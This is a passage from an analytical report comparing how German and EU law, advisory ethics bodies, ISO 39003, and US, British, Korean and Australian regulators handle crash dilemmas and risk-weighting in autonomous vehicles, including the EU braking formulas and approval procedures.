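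Non-involved parties have also lost their special position. The decree still mentions "uninvolved third parties" but gives them exactly the same protection as other road users. Someone sitting on a bench and a cyclist in heavy traffic therefore have the same standing when weighed against a robotaxi passenger. It is no longer necessary to decide who counts as non-involved, which the Ethics Commission had never explained. The decree also drops the idea that people who create a traffic risk owe something extra to people who don't.

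The Ethics Commission had worried that the state might require passengers to sacrifice themselves. The decree instead guards against the car's owner or manufacturer putting passengers first.

### The European clauses

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs type approval for driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Annex II contains the performance requirements, and points 2.1.1 to 2.1.2 deal with emergencies.

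Point 2.1.1 requires the ADS to detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer in response. It must prevent reasonably foreseeable crashes and "minimise risks" to the people in the vehicle and everyone else on the road. Point 2.1.1.1 bans any weighting by personal characteristics when the system cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another. Point 2.1.1.2 is the EU's version of the Mercedes rule. It applies in every emergency, whereas the German rule applies only when saving the occupants would endanger people outside the vehicle. Under point 2.1.2, the avoidance strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account, but the other points all use "shall".

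Kirchmair finds the same gap here as in the German Act. He thinks "minimise risks" may or may not include steering towards a smaller group to spare a larger one, depending on interpretation.

The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but changed none of these points. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revises some definitions, a diagram and a paragraph on suppliers, and adds an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. In August 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the version of 24 March, the day the amendment took effect, as current.

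The new annex requires a self-parking car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or are already in it. The car may never exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower limit where the car park requires one. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs almost 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only about 65 centimetres from 10 km/h, not counting reaction time. The manufacturer can therefore meet the rule by making the car drive slowly enough that a dilemma hardly ever arises. The Ethics Commission had recommended this approach in general terms, but on a country road it would slow traffic almost to a standstill.

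### Numbers for braking

Annex III of the 2022 regulation is much more precise than the ethical clauses. For a road user who cuts into the vehicle's lane, it sets the shortest warning at which the vehicle must still avoid a crash. The values in the annex follow the formula

$$TTC = \frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

*TTC* is the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed. *v_rel* is the closing speed, and *β* is the vehicle's assumed maximum braking, normally 6 metres per second squared. The remaining terms allow for the 0.1 seconds before braking starts (*ρ*) and the 0.3 seconds it takes to build up (*τ*). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The vehicle must not hit another road user who was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in and leaves a larger gap than that.

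A shuttle bus with standing passengers faces a less strict requirement when another vehicle cuts in. The regulation's formula uses a braking rate of only 2.4 metres per second squared, presumably because harder braking would throw people to the floor. This raises the required gap at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. The shuttle may brake harder, but the formula doesn't require it to. When the person in danger is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the braking rate in the formula returns to 6 metres per second squared, even if the shuttle has standing passengers.

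The European Commission has thus decided that standing passengers should bear little risk to protect a driver who cuts in, but considerably more to protect a pedestrian. This is an ethics setting in binding law, although the regulation presents it as a braking parameter. It shows that officials can quantify a trade-off between the safety of occupants and that of people outside the vehicle.

EU law also requires the vehicle, at speeds up to 60 km/h, to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The girl in Santa Monica came out from behind a large SUV, and the Waymo Jaguar slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. To meet the EU threshold, it would have had to slow to about 4.6 mph. An examiner could quickly check whether it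 did from the vehicle's speed record.

The regulation's precise requirements do not extend to dilemmas. If someone cuts in too late or crosses too fast for the vehicle to avoid them, the manufacturer may switch the ADS from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity. It may do so only if it can demonstrate that the switch makes the occupants and other road users safer, for example by giving braking priority over another manoeuvre. In a dilemma, making one person safer makes another less safe, and the regulation does not specify how to weigh the two.

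The German decree similarly requires the vehicle to identify people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to every legally protected interest, predict how everything will move, and carry out a manoeuvre that matches the result. The provision does not specify how much weight each interest should receive. Its only number is an assumption that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared.

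### What an approval authority checks

In Germany the manufacturer must apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), declare that the vehicle meets the requirements, and submit a functional description, an operating manual, a safety concept, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA, or an outside expert it appoints, examines the documents and chooses tests from the manufacturer's catalogue. Some of the tests must take place in real traffic. Together the tests must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than one driven by a person.

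The EU procedure divides the manufacturer's documents into three parts. The manufacturer submits a short information document, which becomes part of the approval, and a longer formal package. It retains the third part, a confidential and detailed safety analysis, which officials may inspect, for instance at its engineering offices. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages safety. Officials then spot-check whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the system works as described, and they conduct or witness a minimum set of tests.

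None of those tests requires the vehicle to choose between people, for example by placing one dummy in the lane and another on the only escape route. The collision tests use one pedestrian who stands still, crosses or swerves in the lane, one cyclist, or a row of obstacles in the vehicle's path. The cut-in tests include unavoidable crashes, but only with one other road user. An authority could add a test that requires such a choice, since the regulation lets it test any requirement in Annex II and ask for extra scenarios, but it does not have to.

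The documents come closer to covering the ethical clauses. The formal package must show that the ADS meets all of Annex II, which includes those clauses. The safety analysis must cover the decision-making behind emergency manoeuvres. The manufacturer must also list every variable the system senses and explain how each affects its behaviour. This could expose a breach of the ban on personal characteristics, because a planner that used an estimate of age would need a variable for it. With a large neural network that drives directly from camera images, however, the list might contain little more than "camera images", even if the network had learned to treat children and adults differently.

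To check the rule on people outside the vehicle, an examiner would want to see the weights in the cost function, or a set of simulated emergencies in which either a passenger or a pedestrian must bear the risk. The regulation does not explicitly require either. Auditors must be qualified in two engineering standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. They must also be able to relate them to cybersecurity, but they do not need training in ethics or constitutional law.

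The EU text also suggests an overall safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer can meet this target regardless of how the deaths are divided between passengers and pedestrians.

German officials have one stronger power once a vehicle is on the market, because the decree from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr then obliges the manufacturer to give the KBA access to software and algorithms on request. An official could use this access to look for a weight that the software assigns to occupants. Crash records would be less useful for this because the data the Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store include position, speed, acceleration and software version, but not the paths the planner rejected or the scores it gave them.

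### Few approvals and little disclosure

In November 2022 the KBA approved a driverless parking system by Bosch and Mercedes for a garage at Stuttgart airport. A car can nearly always stop at parking speeds, so the approval barely tested the clauses on endangered lives. Progress on open roads has been slow. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, calls the 2022 decree a milestone in its paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), but complains that the move from testing to regular operation has stalled. The number of pilot projects is a poor guide to how many vehicles have passed the full procedure, because the KBA issues operating permits for vehicles and not for projects, as the government stressed in a reply to questions from members of the Bundestag.

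Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers may register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt rules by July 2024 that would allow unlimited production. It lifted the cap in March 2026, but only for valet parking.

More approvals would not necessarily reveal more about how vehicles are programmed to act in a crash. When authorities attach results to an EU certificate, they follow a model form. It has headings for documents, test scenarios and safety management, but none for how the system divides risk among people. The manufacturer keeps the detailed analysis.

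### Three people or one

In the earlier case, a car with failed brakes is heading for three people and can turn only towards one person on the pavement. One manufacturer might program its cars to turn and another to stay in the lane. Neither design uses personal characteristics, no property is at stake, and no occupant gains from either choice. The first manufacturer can cite the duty to reduce harm, and the second can cite the guarantee of human dignity, which most German legal scholars interpret as a strict ban on offsetting lives. The KBA might object to the first design on constitutional grounds, but the Act contains no rule it could apply to either.

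Kirchmair's main criticism is that once a manufacturer has put people before objects, ignored personal characteristics and avoided favouring occupants, only a general duty to reduce harm remains, which can produce many different outcomes. He thinks companies have no right to make such life-and-death decisions and little reason to face them openly, since doing so doesn't help sell cars. He argues that a law for software has to contain numbers.

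He also argues that lawmakers cannot stay neutral. If they ban counting lives, people die whom the car could have saved. If they require it, the state shares responsibility for the deaths in the smaller group. A rule that cars never turn sacrifices the larger group whenever it is straight ahead, and choosing at random leads to more deaths over time than sparing the larger group. If lawmakers do nothing, as in Germany, private companies decide. He thinks every option needs a justification, and he leans towards sparing the larger group.

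Yet Kirchmair finds it understandable that German law has no official rule for counting lives. The Ethics Commission had failed to agree on the question, and German history, the Kantian tradition and the constitution all weigh against such a rule. It would also have invited comparison with the provision on hijacked aircraft that the Federal Constitutional Court struck down. By leaving the rule out, parliament avoided ordering anyone's death, although a state authority still has to approve the cars that make the choice.

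A technical argument also supports restraint. Kirchmair expects that software may soon be able to count the people on each path, but probably not predict which of them would suffer life-threatening injuries. A simple rule to spare the larger group could make a car kill one person to save three others from bruises. The government's bill also provided for a review after 2023, which suggests its drafters saw the Act as a first attempt. The decree's collision rules, as amended up to May 2026, still do not address group size.

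Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Ethics Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, has doubted that the traditional position can last. Kirchmair quotes his suspicion that people can treat one life as equal to any number of lives only while such choices "remain textbook fictions". Hilgendorf still considers it unlawful to kill an innocent person to save others, but also sees a legal duty to keep deaths as low as possible. A statute containing both views would have reproduced the tension in the Ethics Commission's rule.

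These are good reasons for parliament not to pick an outcome, but they don't explain why it never asked manufacturers to disclose the outcomes they pick. It could have required manufacturers to state in each safety concept whether the size of a group affects the vehicle's choice of path. The KBA could then have tested that statement in simulation without anyone having to settle the ethics first.

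## What do other official ethics guidelines say about crash dilemmas?

German and EU lawmakers left open whether a car may hit one person to spare three. Advisory bodies have more freedom because their recommendations aren't binding, and several have discussed crash dilemmas since the German Ethics Commission reported in 2017. They disagree about whether the number of victims should matter, and about much else.

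### The European expert group

In June 2019 an independent group of 14 experts in ethics, law, philosophy and automated driving began work for the European Commission, with the French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon as chair. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), makes 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. None is binding, and the Commission added a notice that the views in the report were not necessarily its own.

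Under Recommendation 1, each new model or software update should cause no more total physical harm than a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving. The German Ethics Commission had proposed a similar test, but the European group added the condition that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should face more risk than under the benchmark. Less congestion or cleaner air cannot make up for extra injuries. Every model has to pass individually, so a manufacturer cannot offset a bad model with better ones in its fleet.

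A car that protects its passengers by endangering cyclists would violate the second condition. The shift of risk from groups to lone walkers in the earlier example of 1,000 dilemmas would not violate it, because both are pedestrians and total pedestrian deaths fall.

The test also lacks a benchmark. In 2020 the group warned that collecting conclusive data on injury and death rates might take decades, because fatal crashes are rare and there were few automated cars. It added that comparisons mislead if automated cars drive mainly in good weather or on motorways. Until policymakers define standard benchmarks, it wanted manufacturers to be open about the ones they use.

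Recommendation 5 aims to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each road user category's share of harm with its share of time on the road. Suppose, using invented figures, that cyclists account for 4 per cent of the hours and 12 per cent of the deaths, while car occupants account for 70 and 49 per cent. The ratio is 3 for cyclists and 0.7 for car occupants. Policymakers could then require manufacturers to show how their cars will lower the cyclists' ratio, for instance by slowing near them or giving them more room, even if other road users get less.

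The group set a limit that harm to the other categories must not rise above today's baseline. This is looser than a limit based on the harm that the safest possible automated car would cause. Here are two designs, again with invented numbers.

| Deaths per year | Car occupants | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Design A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Design B | 50 | 12 | 62 |

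Both designs stay within the limit. Recommendation 5 permits design B and, given its aim, seems to favour it, although B kills two more people than A.

Bonnefon and colleagues denied that such programming would value a cyclist's safety more highly than anyone else's. They saw it as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now. That is a respectable reason, but an engineer would probably make the correction with a wider safety margin or a higher weight on harm to cyclists, and the car will drive the same way whatever the reason for the change.

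### Why the group offered no formula

Recommendation 6 covers dilemmas, which the group defined as critical situations where the vehicle cannot avoid harming at least one person or group and its behaviour determines which. The group did not prescribe outcomes, for two reasons. First, letting a car actively select a specific individual to hit may be unethical and illegal, because it could violate human dignity and the duty to do no harm. Second, the outcome of each manoeuvre will be very uncertain, and it is hard to identify when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma.

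The group therefore treated dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management". The outcome results from how the car distributes risk all the time, and nobody programs it separately. A car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. The group thought manufacturers might need this assurance to be confident enough to put cars on the road.

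An examiner could check part of this. For example, they could use the speed record of the Waymo Jaguar in Santa Monica to help judge whether it should have slowed earlier beside a queue of vehicles outside a school. Checking whether a car distributes risk fairly is much harder, because the group did not propose a target ratio or a weight.

The two reasons are also hard to reconcile. Uncertainty is a good argument against a separate dilemma mode. But if the car uses the same weights all the time, those weights determine whom it hits in an emergency, so an engineer who sets the weight for cyclists decides in advance how they will fare. If it is wrong to let a car choose between individuals, continuous weighting has the same problem. The group could answer, as Christoph Lütge did for the German commission, that a general setting is not a decision about anybody in particular, but the same doubts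 apply to that answer here.

The group wanted the public, not only experts, to discuss whether extra protection for some road users is acceptable and what recommendation 6 would mean in practice. Inclusive deliberation is one of its eight guiding principles because the other principles can conflict in practice and nobody can apply them by "a mechanical top-down procedure". The group was also responding to a fear that developers might program cars to select victims by secret or unacceptable criteria. Under recommendation 6, officials and companies should reassure the public about the approach and consult people on its implications, but it includes no provision for what happens if the public dislikes the approach itself.

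### Five French options

The French government consulted a new advisory body, the National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics. *Ethical Issues Regarding “Autonomous Vehicles”* (2022) is the English text of the committee's opinion, adopted in April 2021. The committee made 19 recommendations but deliberately made none about crash dilemmas.

The committee thought that much of the debate was confused. A dilemma in the philosophical sense is a thought experiment about human moral choice, whereas a car calculates and does not reason, so the committee considered it meaningless to speak of a machine's "decision to kill". Designers decide beforehand which differences between people and objects the software will register and how it will select an action. This view rightly places responsibility with the designers, but it does not settle how they should make those two choices.

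The committee went on to list five possibilities, which can be combined:

- ban automated vehicles from certain areas;
- keep them in separate lanes;
- program them to choose at random in a dilemma;
- write explicit rules into legislation, with attention to whether software can follow them;
- give dilemmas no special treatment in the software.

The first two possibilities are ways of preventing dilemmas. Random choice is meant to break the causal chain leading to the harm, so that people would stop attributing morality to the car. I doubt it would, because a designer who installs a lottery has still caused the car to hit somebody. The last possibility is close to the European group's approach but lacks its fairness conditions, and software with no category for dilemmas will still have weights.

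The committee was firmer on ordinary driving, where it would allow only standardised and certified driving modes, because one person's driving style affects other people's safety. It was thinking of sporty or economical driving, but the reasoning would apply equally to an owner who wanted the car to favour its passengers.

### A standard that counts lives

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary technical standards. One of them, ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), gives manufacturers guidance on the ethics of autonomous vehicles. It applies only to Level 5 vehicles, so it excludes robotaxis such as Waymo's. Manufacturers may replace the suggested values and principles with their own and may assess themselves. According to its opening clause, the standard gives no guidance on the desired outcomes of decisions.

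The clause on unavoidable collisions nevertheless includes example rules that give fairly definite guidance on outcomes. The car should put protecting human life ahead of preventing property damage or minor injuries to other people. When lives are at stake on both sides, it should protect the larger group if the difference in numbers is evident. If the numbers are equal or nearly equal, it should protect whoever it detected first. It should ignore age, gender and physical or mental condition, and when choosing between lives it should also ignore what type of road user each person is.

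The first-detected rule comes from queueing theory. ISO wants it because it prevents a machine from wavering between two equally good options. A driver who keeps changing his mind about whether to beat a train to a level crossing, for example, can end up stopped on the tracks.

Of all the advisory texts, this comes closest to something an engineer could program, although the engineer would need to know whether two against one is an "evident" difference. Relying on order of detection could also work against children, even though the rule ignores age, because sensors will often detect an adult in the open before a small child behind a parked car. If the Waymo Jaguar had faced a choice between the girl and the crossing guard, it would quite possibly have detected the guard first and protected the guard.

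ISO also favours the people in the car. The vehicle may damage itself to save someone else, for instance by blocking a car about to hit a pedestrian, but not if its own passengers would be hurt. An annex discusses two American fighter pilots who died in 1953 and 1954 after staying with failing aircraft to protect people on the ground. ISO concludes that the main question is how much measured risk a vehicle should take for others, but its own limit rules out any expected injury to occupants and so leaves little room for such risk. One defence of the limit is that passengers, unlike the pilots, have not chosen the danger.

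The occupant rule can conflict with the counting rule. If the car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, the counting rule would save the pedestrians and the occupant rule would save the passenger. The occupant rule seems to take priority, because the annex compares numbers only for people outside the car. Another annex contains a deliberately simple starting plan, in which the car treats all people and objects as equal and goes strictly by the order in which they appear. This plan conflicts with both the priority for human life and the counting rule.

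### The answers side by side

The table sets these three documents beside the German and EU texts.

| Text and status | May numbers count? | May personal characteristics count? | Occupants or outsiders first? | Does fault or rule-breaking matter? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017, advisory | No offsetting of victims, but general programming for fewer injuries may be justifiable | No | Occupants need not sacrifice themselves but may not sacrifice non-involved parties | Taking part in creating the traffic risk matters | Left open |
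| German Act and decree, binding | No rule | Not where lives are in danger | Outsiders may not rank below occupants | Non-involved people get the same protection as other road users | The manufacturer, subject to approval |
| EU regulation, binding | No rule | Not where lives are in danger | Outsiders may not rank below occupants | No rule in the clauses on emergencies | The manufacturer, subject to approval |
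| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020, advisory | Total harm must not rise; no rule on group size | Extra caution around children and disabled people is allowed | Categories that suffer most for their time on the road may get more protection | No rule on victims' fault; the car may break a traffic rule for safety | Manufacturers, policymakers and researchers, with public deliberation |
| National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics, 2021, advisory | No position | No position | No position | No position | Parliament, if there are to be explicit rules |
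| ISO 39003, 2023, voluntary | Yes, if the difference is evident | No | Occupants may not be hurt to save others | No clear rule on victims' fault; conflicting advice on the car's own rule-breaking | The manufacturer |

ISO's guidance and the EU regulation conflict most sharply over the people in the car. Suppose a car can save a pedestrian's life only by hitting a wall, which would probably break its passenger's wrist. Under ISO's guidance, the car should not hit the wall. A manufacturer that programmed this would rank the pedestrian's life below the passenger's wrist, which is hard to reconcile with the EU rule that outsiders may not rank below occupants. The EU regulation does not cover the Level 5 cars that ISO's standard addresses, but a company that used the standard as a general guide to good practice could have trouble complying with the EU rule.

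### Vulnerable people and careless people

The European group and ISO also disagree about cyclists. Under recommendation 5, a car may give a cyclist more protection than a motorist, and under recommendation 6, that preference carries over into dilemmas. ISO wants cars to drive considerately around vulnerable road users in normal traffic, but says a road user's category should no longer count once lives are at stake on both sides. In a dilemma with one cyclist on the left and one motorcyclist on the right, the decision would depend on how badly each category fares on the roads under the European approach, and on which of them the sensors detected first under ISO's.

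Official guidelines appear to agree on personal characteristics, and the European group endorsed the German ban on using age or gender to program crash avoidance. But it also suggested that cars might be more cautious around young children, wheelchair users and blind or partially sighted people. The two positions would be compatible if the extra caution stopped when an emergency began, but the group itself says there is no such moment.

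Goodall's formula partly solves this problem because it keeps the probability of an outcome separate from its severity. A child is more likely to change direction suddenly, so a planner can predict a wider range of paths and leave more room without counting a child's injury as worse than an adult's. Frailty is more difficult because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. A car that predicts injuries accurately would therefore in effect use age, in the older person's favour.

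None of the official texts in the table gives a clear instruction to protect people less for breaking a traffic rule. ISO advises that cars yield even to people who act illegally. One of its policies does call for minimising the impact on "respectful entities" in a collision. An engineer might read this as a preference for well-behaved road users, but "respectful" is probably a slip for "respective".

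A Japanese research society, the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences (IATSS), takes the opposite view of fault. Its *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* discusses a pedestrian who suddenly dashes in front of a car. The car can brake and hit the pedestrian, swerve into a wall and endanger its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger someone standing there. IATSS gives priority to the occupant and the bystander because neither of them took the risk. IATSS also says the creator of the driving system should not be criminally responsible if the person who ran out dies.

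IATSS is not a government body, and its conclusion concerns punishment after a crash rather than how cars should be programmed beforehand. Still, its reasoning offers a useful contrast. If a nine-year-old runs out between parked vehicles, Bonnefon and colleagues would treat that unpredictability as a reason to take more care around children. Under the IATSS reasoning, unless it makes an exception for age, the sudden dash is a reason to give the child lower priority than everyone else. A car could follow both approaches by slowing down near the school and, if that failed, braking without swerving.

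The European group would let the car itself break a traffic rule to make people safer, but not for comfort or efficiency, provided that the car's decision can be explained afterwards and a court can judge it. ISO gives conflicting instructions on the same page. Its policy on protecting other road users is to limit harm even if this violates traffic laws, but the maxim from which it derives that policy excludes illegal acts, on the ground that other people cannot foresee them.

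### "Minimise harm"

Nearly every text includes some version of the instruction to minimise harm, but its meaning varies. For the European group, it means doing no worse than conventional driving, both overall and for each category of road user. In ISO's standard, it includes counting lives, but only those of people outside the car. Kirchmair noted that the phrase "minimise risks" in the EU regulation leaves open whether the number of people affected matters.

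France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics blurred the differences further when it summarized the German rules on dilemmas. It said they put people before animals and property, make no distinction between people, and do not sacrifice people not involved in the vehicle's use. The German commission's ban was narrower, covering only distinctions based on personal characteristics. The summary also omits the commission's two statements about the number of victims.

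South Korea's transport ministry used similar language in the ethics guidelines it announced in December 2020. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *자율주행차 윤리‧보안‧안전 가이드라인 3종 발표* (2020), the guidelines are not binding and rest on four basic values: human safety and welfare, free and safe mobility, putting human life ahead of animals and property, and minimizing personal and social losses from accidents. "Social losses" could cover deaths, medical costs or a blocked motorway.

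The Korean guidelines are unusually explicit in making designers responsible for crash dilemmas. *Development of Dilemma Situations and Driving Strategies to Secure Driving Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) quotes item 3.1.2, which requires designers to make the vehicle obey the law and, where they expect an accident in a situation that no law covers, to set principles for its behaviour that fit the basic values. A table of duties published by the insurance institute KIDI (2021) adds that designers should consider the protection of occupants and minimise damage in a crash. If protecting the passenger means more damage to someone else, the designer has to choose. German law has much the same result, but readers have to infer it from what parliament left out.

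Starting from item 3.1.2, Park and colleagues defined a dilemma as any situation where the criteria for the car's behaviour are unclear and an accident is likely. They studied only encounters between cars, leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. After interviewing seven specialists, they replaced three of their seven candidate situations with new ones. The final list includes two cars moving into the same lane from opposite sides, and a car that has to cross the centre line to get past a parked vehicle. Although item 3.1.2 concerns accidents that no law covers, they used the priorities in Korea's Road Traffic Act for guidance and so treated these situations largely as questions of right of way.

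## How do the United States, Britain, Australia and the UN treat crash dilemmas?

German and EU law forbid at least some grounds for choosing whom to endanger. The United States, Britain, Australia and the UN rely mainly on a general safety standard, such as the performance of a careful human driver, and largely leave manufacturers to work out what that standard requires in a crash dilemma. At first, American officials asked for more detail. In 2016 they asked manufacturers to explain how their vehicles would resolve such dilemmas, but they dropped the question a year later.

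### A question the United States stopped asking

The US Department of Transportation and NHTSA raised the question of crash dilemmas in the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016. The policy invited companies to send NHTSA a voluntary safety assessment covering fifteen subjects, including "ethical considerations". It noted that a vehicle's programming may contain a decision rule with serious ethical consequences even if nobody meant to write one. It called on companies to make such decisions "consciously and intentionally".

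The policy described safety, mobility and legality as aims that most drivers share. These aims can conflict when a double-parked van blocks a two-lane road and a car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line, which most states forbid. The safety of different people can also conflict, when a car can protect the people in one vehicle only at the expense of people in another. The policy resolved neither conflict. It called for companies to develop their algorithms openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users, and to find broadly acceptable solutions.

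No engineer could have used that as a design specification. But a company that answered properly would have had to write down its ethics setting, which neither German nor EU law clearly requires today.

NHTSA replaced the policy in September 2017 with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which cut the fifteen subjects to twelve by dropping ethical considerations, privacy and registration. The agency still called ethics important, but as a matter for further discussion and research. The 2017 document was still NHTSA's most recent guidance in July 2026, when *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announced a successor. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters for the new guidance, including work zones, remote assistance, accessible design and behaviour after a crash. None is devoted to ethics, although one on "behavioral competencies" could cover how a vehicle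 divides risk. The public has until July 2027 to suggest this.

Binding rules are further off. In March 2026 NHTSA began a rulemaking on how well an ADS must perform, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes the planned requirements as a response to mishaps on the road. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that any resulting standard and its test procedures would have to be objective, as with other federal vehicle standards. A rule such as "Treat all road users fairly" would not meet that requirement, but a limit on how much more a planner may weigh a passenger's injury than a pedestrian's might, if the agency could devise a test for it.

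NHTSA can exempt vehicles, such as those without steering wheels, from existing standards on whatever terms it considers appropriate. Since June 2025 it has planned to adjust those terms as a vehicle's driving system develops. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption in July 2026 for 2,500 vehicles over two years. NHTSA could presumably require a company seeking an exemption to disclose how its software weighs passengers against pedestrians. It could not use this power on a manufacturer whose vehicles meet the ordinary standards, because that manufacturer needs no exemption.

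Congress has not passed a national framework. A bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would stop states from banning autonomous passenger vehicles, but in August the Eno Center thought it unlikely to pass in the current session. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Until Congress acts, the rules depend on where the car is. California revised its permit system in April, adding driverless freight and new requirements on data and emergency crews. Washington, DC still requires a driver. All Virginia News (2026) reports in *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* that the state has no specific law on testing or deployment, though a group of legislators voted in August to recommend a phased pilot. Crash dilemmas hardly come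 up in these places, where the disputes are about jobs, access for disabled people, emergency crews and who gets to regulate.

### Careful and competent in Britain

Britain's general standard is in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. In judging this, the secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

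Manufacturers could achieve both results with very different ethics settings, because both concern the overall level of safety. The Act has no rule on whom a vehicle should protect when it cannot protect everyone, or on whether the number of victims or their personal characteristics should matter, though the statement could include one. The Department for Transport began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025, and under the Act ministers must consult industry, road users and road safety groups before settling the text. Ministers also have a general duty under equality law to consider how their policies affect people of different ages and sexes and disabled people. This duty applies to the people writing the principles, but an engineer could not derive from it how a car should treat an elderly pedestrian.

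In a 2018 consultation paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they put on human lives. They also asked whether an automated vehicle should mount the pavement to avoid a collision or let an ambulance through, and whether it may edge forward through a crowd even if this might hurt a pedestrian who refuses to move. The Act doesn't answer these questions or require developers to publish an ethics policy.

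### Why Australia left ethics out

Most of these governments never explained why they have no rule for dilemmas, but Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC), which advises the country's transport ministers, did. In a 2018 impact statement, it recommended that companies certify their own systems against eleven safety criteria and decided against adding one on ethics. Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues set out the NTC's reasoning and reply to it in *Government’s Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*.

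The NTC thought that the safety criteria already covered most of the ethical issues, so a separate ethical criterion would duplicate them and might conflict with them. It also cited a paper by the Swedish researchers Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson, who argued that a well-designed vehicle would rarely have to face a dilemma. The NTC conceded that its criteria might not help an ADS with a decision involving human lives, but added that nobody could program such decisions into a vehicle.

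The concession undermines the first reason, since a new criterion can't duplicate the others on a point they don't cover. The claim about programming is also wrong if it means that software will not determine who gets hit, because a car that always brakes in its lane is carrying out a response somebody chose months earlier.

Rafiee and colleagues test the criteria on their own case. An autonomous vehicle is driving on a highway with a motorcyclist close behind when a child appears from between parked cars. If the vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist crashes into it and dies. If the vehicle keeps going, it hits the child.

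They concentrate on four of the criteria. The manufacturer must justify its design and testing, define the operational design domain (ODD), show that the vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition" (such as a safe stop) when it cannot continue, and demonstrate that it responds well to other road users, including vulnerable ones. But meeting these criteria doesn't resolve the dilemma. The motorcyclist may still be there after thorough testing, the road may lie within the ODD, stopping would kill one of the two potential victims, and both are vulnerable road users.

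The European clauses don't resolve the case either, because they protect people outside the vehicle from being ranked below its occupants, and here both people are outside. But under ISO 39003, the voluntary standard for Level 5 vehicles, a car that must choose between one life and another should protect the person it detected first. The car has been tracking the motorcyclist for some time, so it would run over the child, a result few regulators would want to defend in public.

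A real planner would have more than two options. As Rafiee and colleagues point out, the vehicle could have slowed earlier or signalled to the motorcyclist to drop back. It could also brake less hard, for example at 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, which would give the motorcyclist a better chance of stopping but put the child at greater risk. Although these intermediate options make the case less like a trolley problem, the ethics setting matters more, because the planner has to weigh one person's risk against the other's to choose among them.

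Rafiee and colleagues want ethics to be a mandatory criterion even while people disagree about its content. They suggest that companies should be open about their programmed priorities, show that their systems treat people fairly whatever their age, gender, race or status, and address potential buyers' worries. They compare this preparation to insurance, which people buy without expecting to claim. They weaken their proposal by accepting that it may not be feasible to give one road user priority over another, and by stating that a government cannot directly dictate how manufacturers program their systems, although the EU's braking formulas come fairly close to doing so.

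Since then, Australian officials have been working on a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law, and the federal government consulted on it in 2024. The NTC's 2022 framework for the law would give the company responsible for an ADS a general duty to keep the system safe, which again leaves the company to decide how to divide harm. Australia also helped draft the UN rules, which are written in a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It is a party to the UN agreement on vehicle approvals but issues no type approvals itself, as its representative mentioned at a January meeting recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

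### Two UN texts

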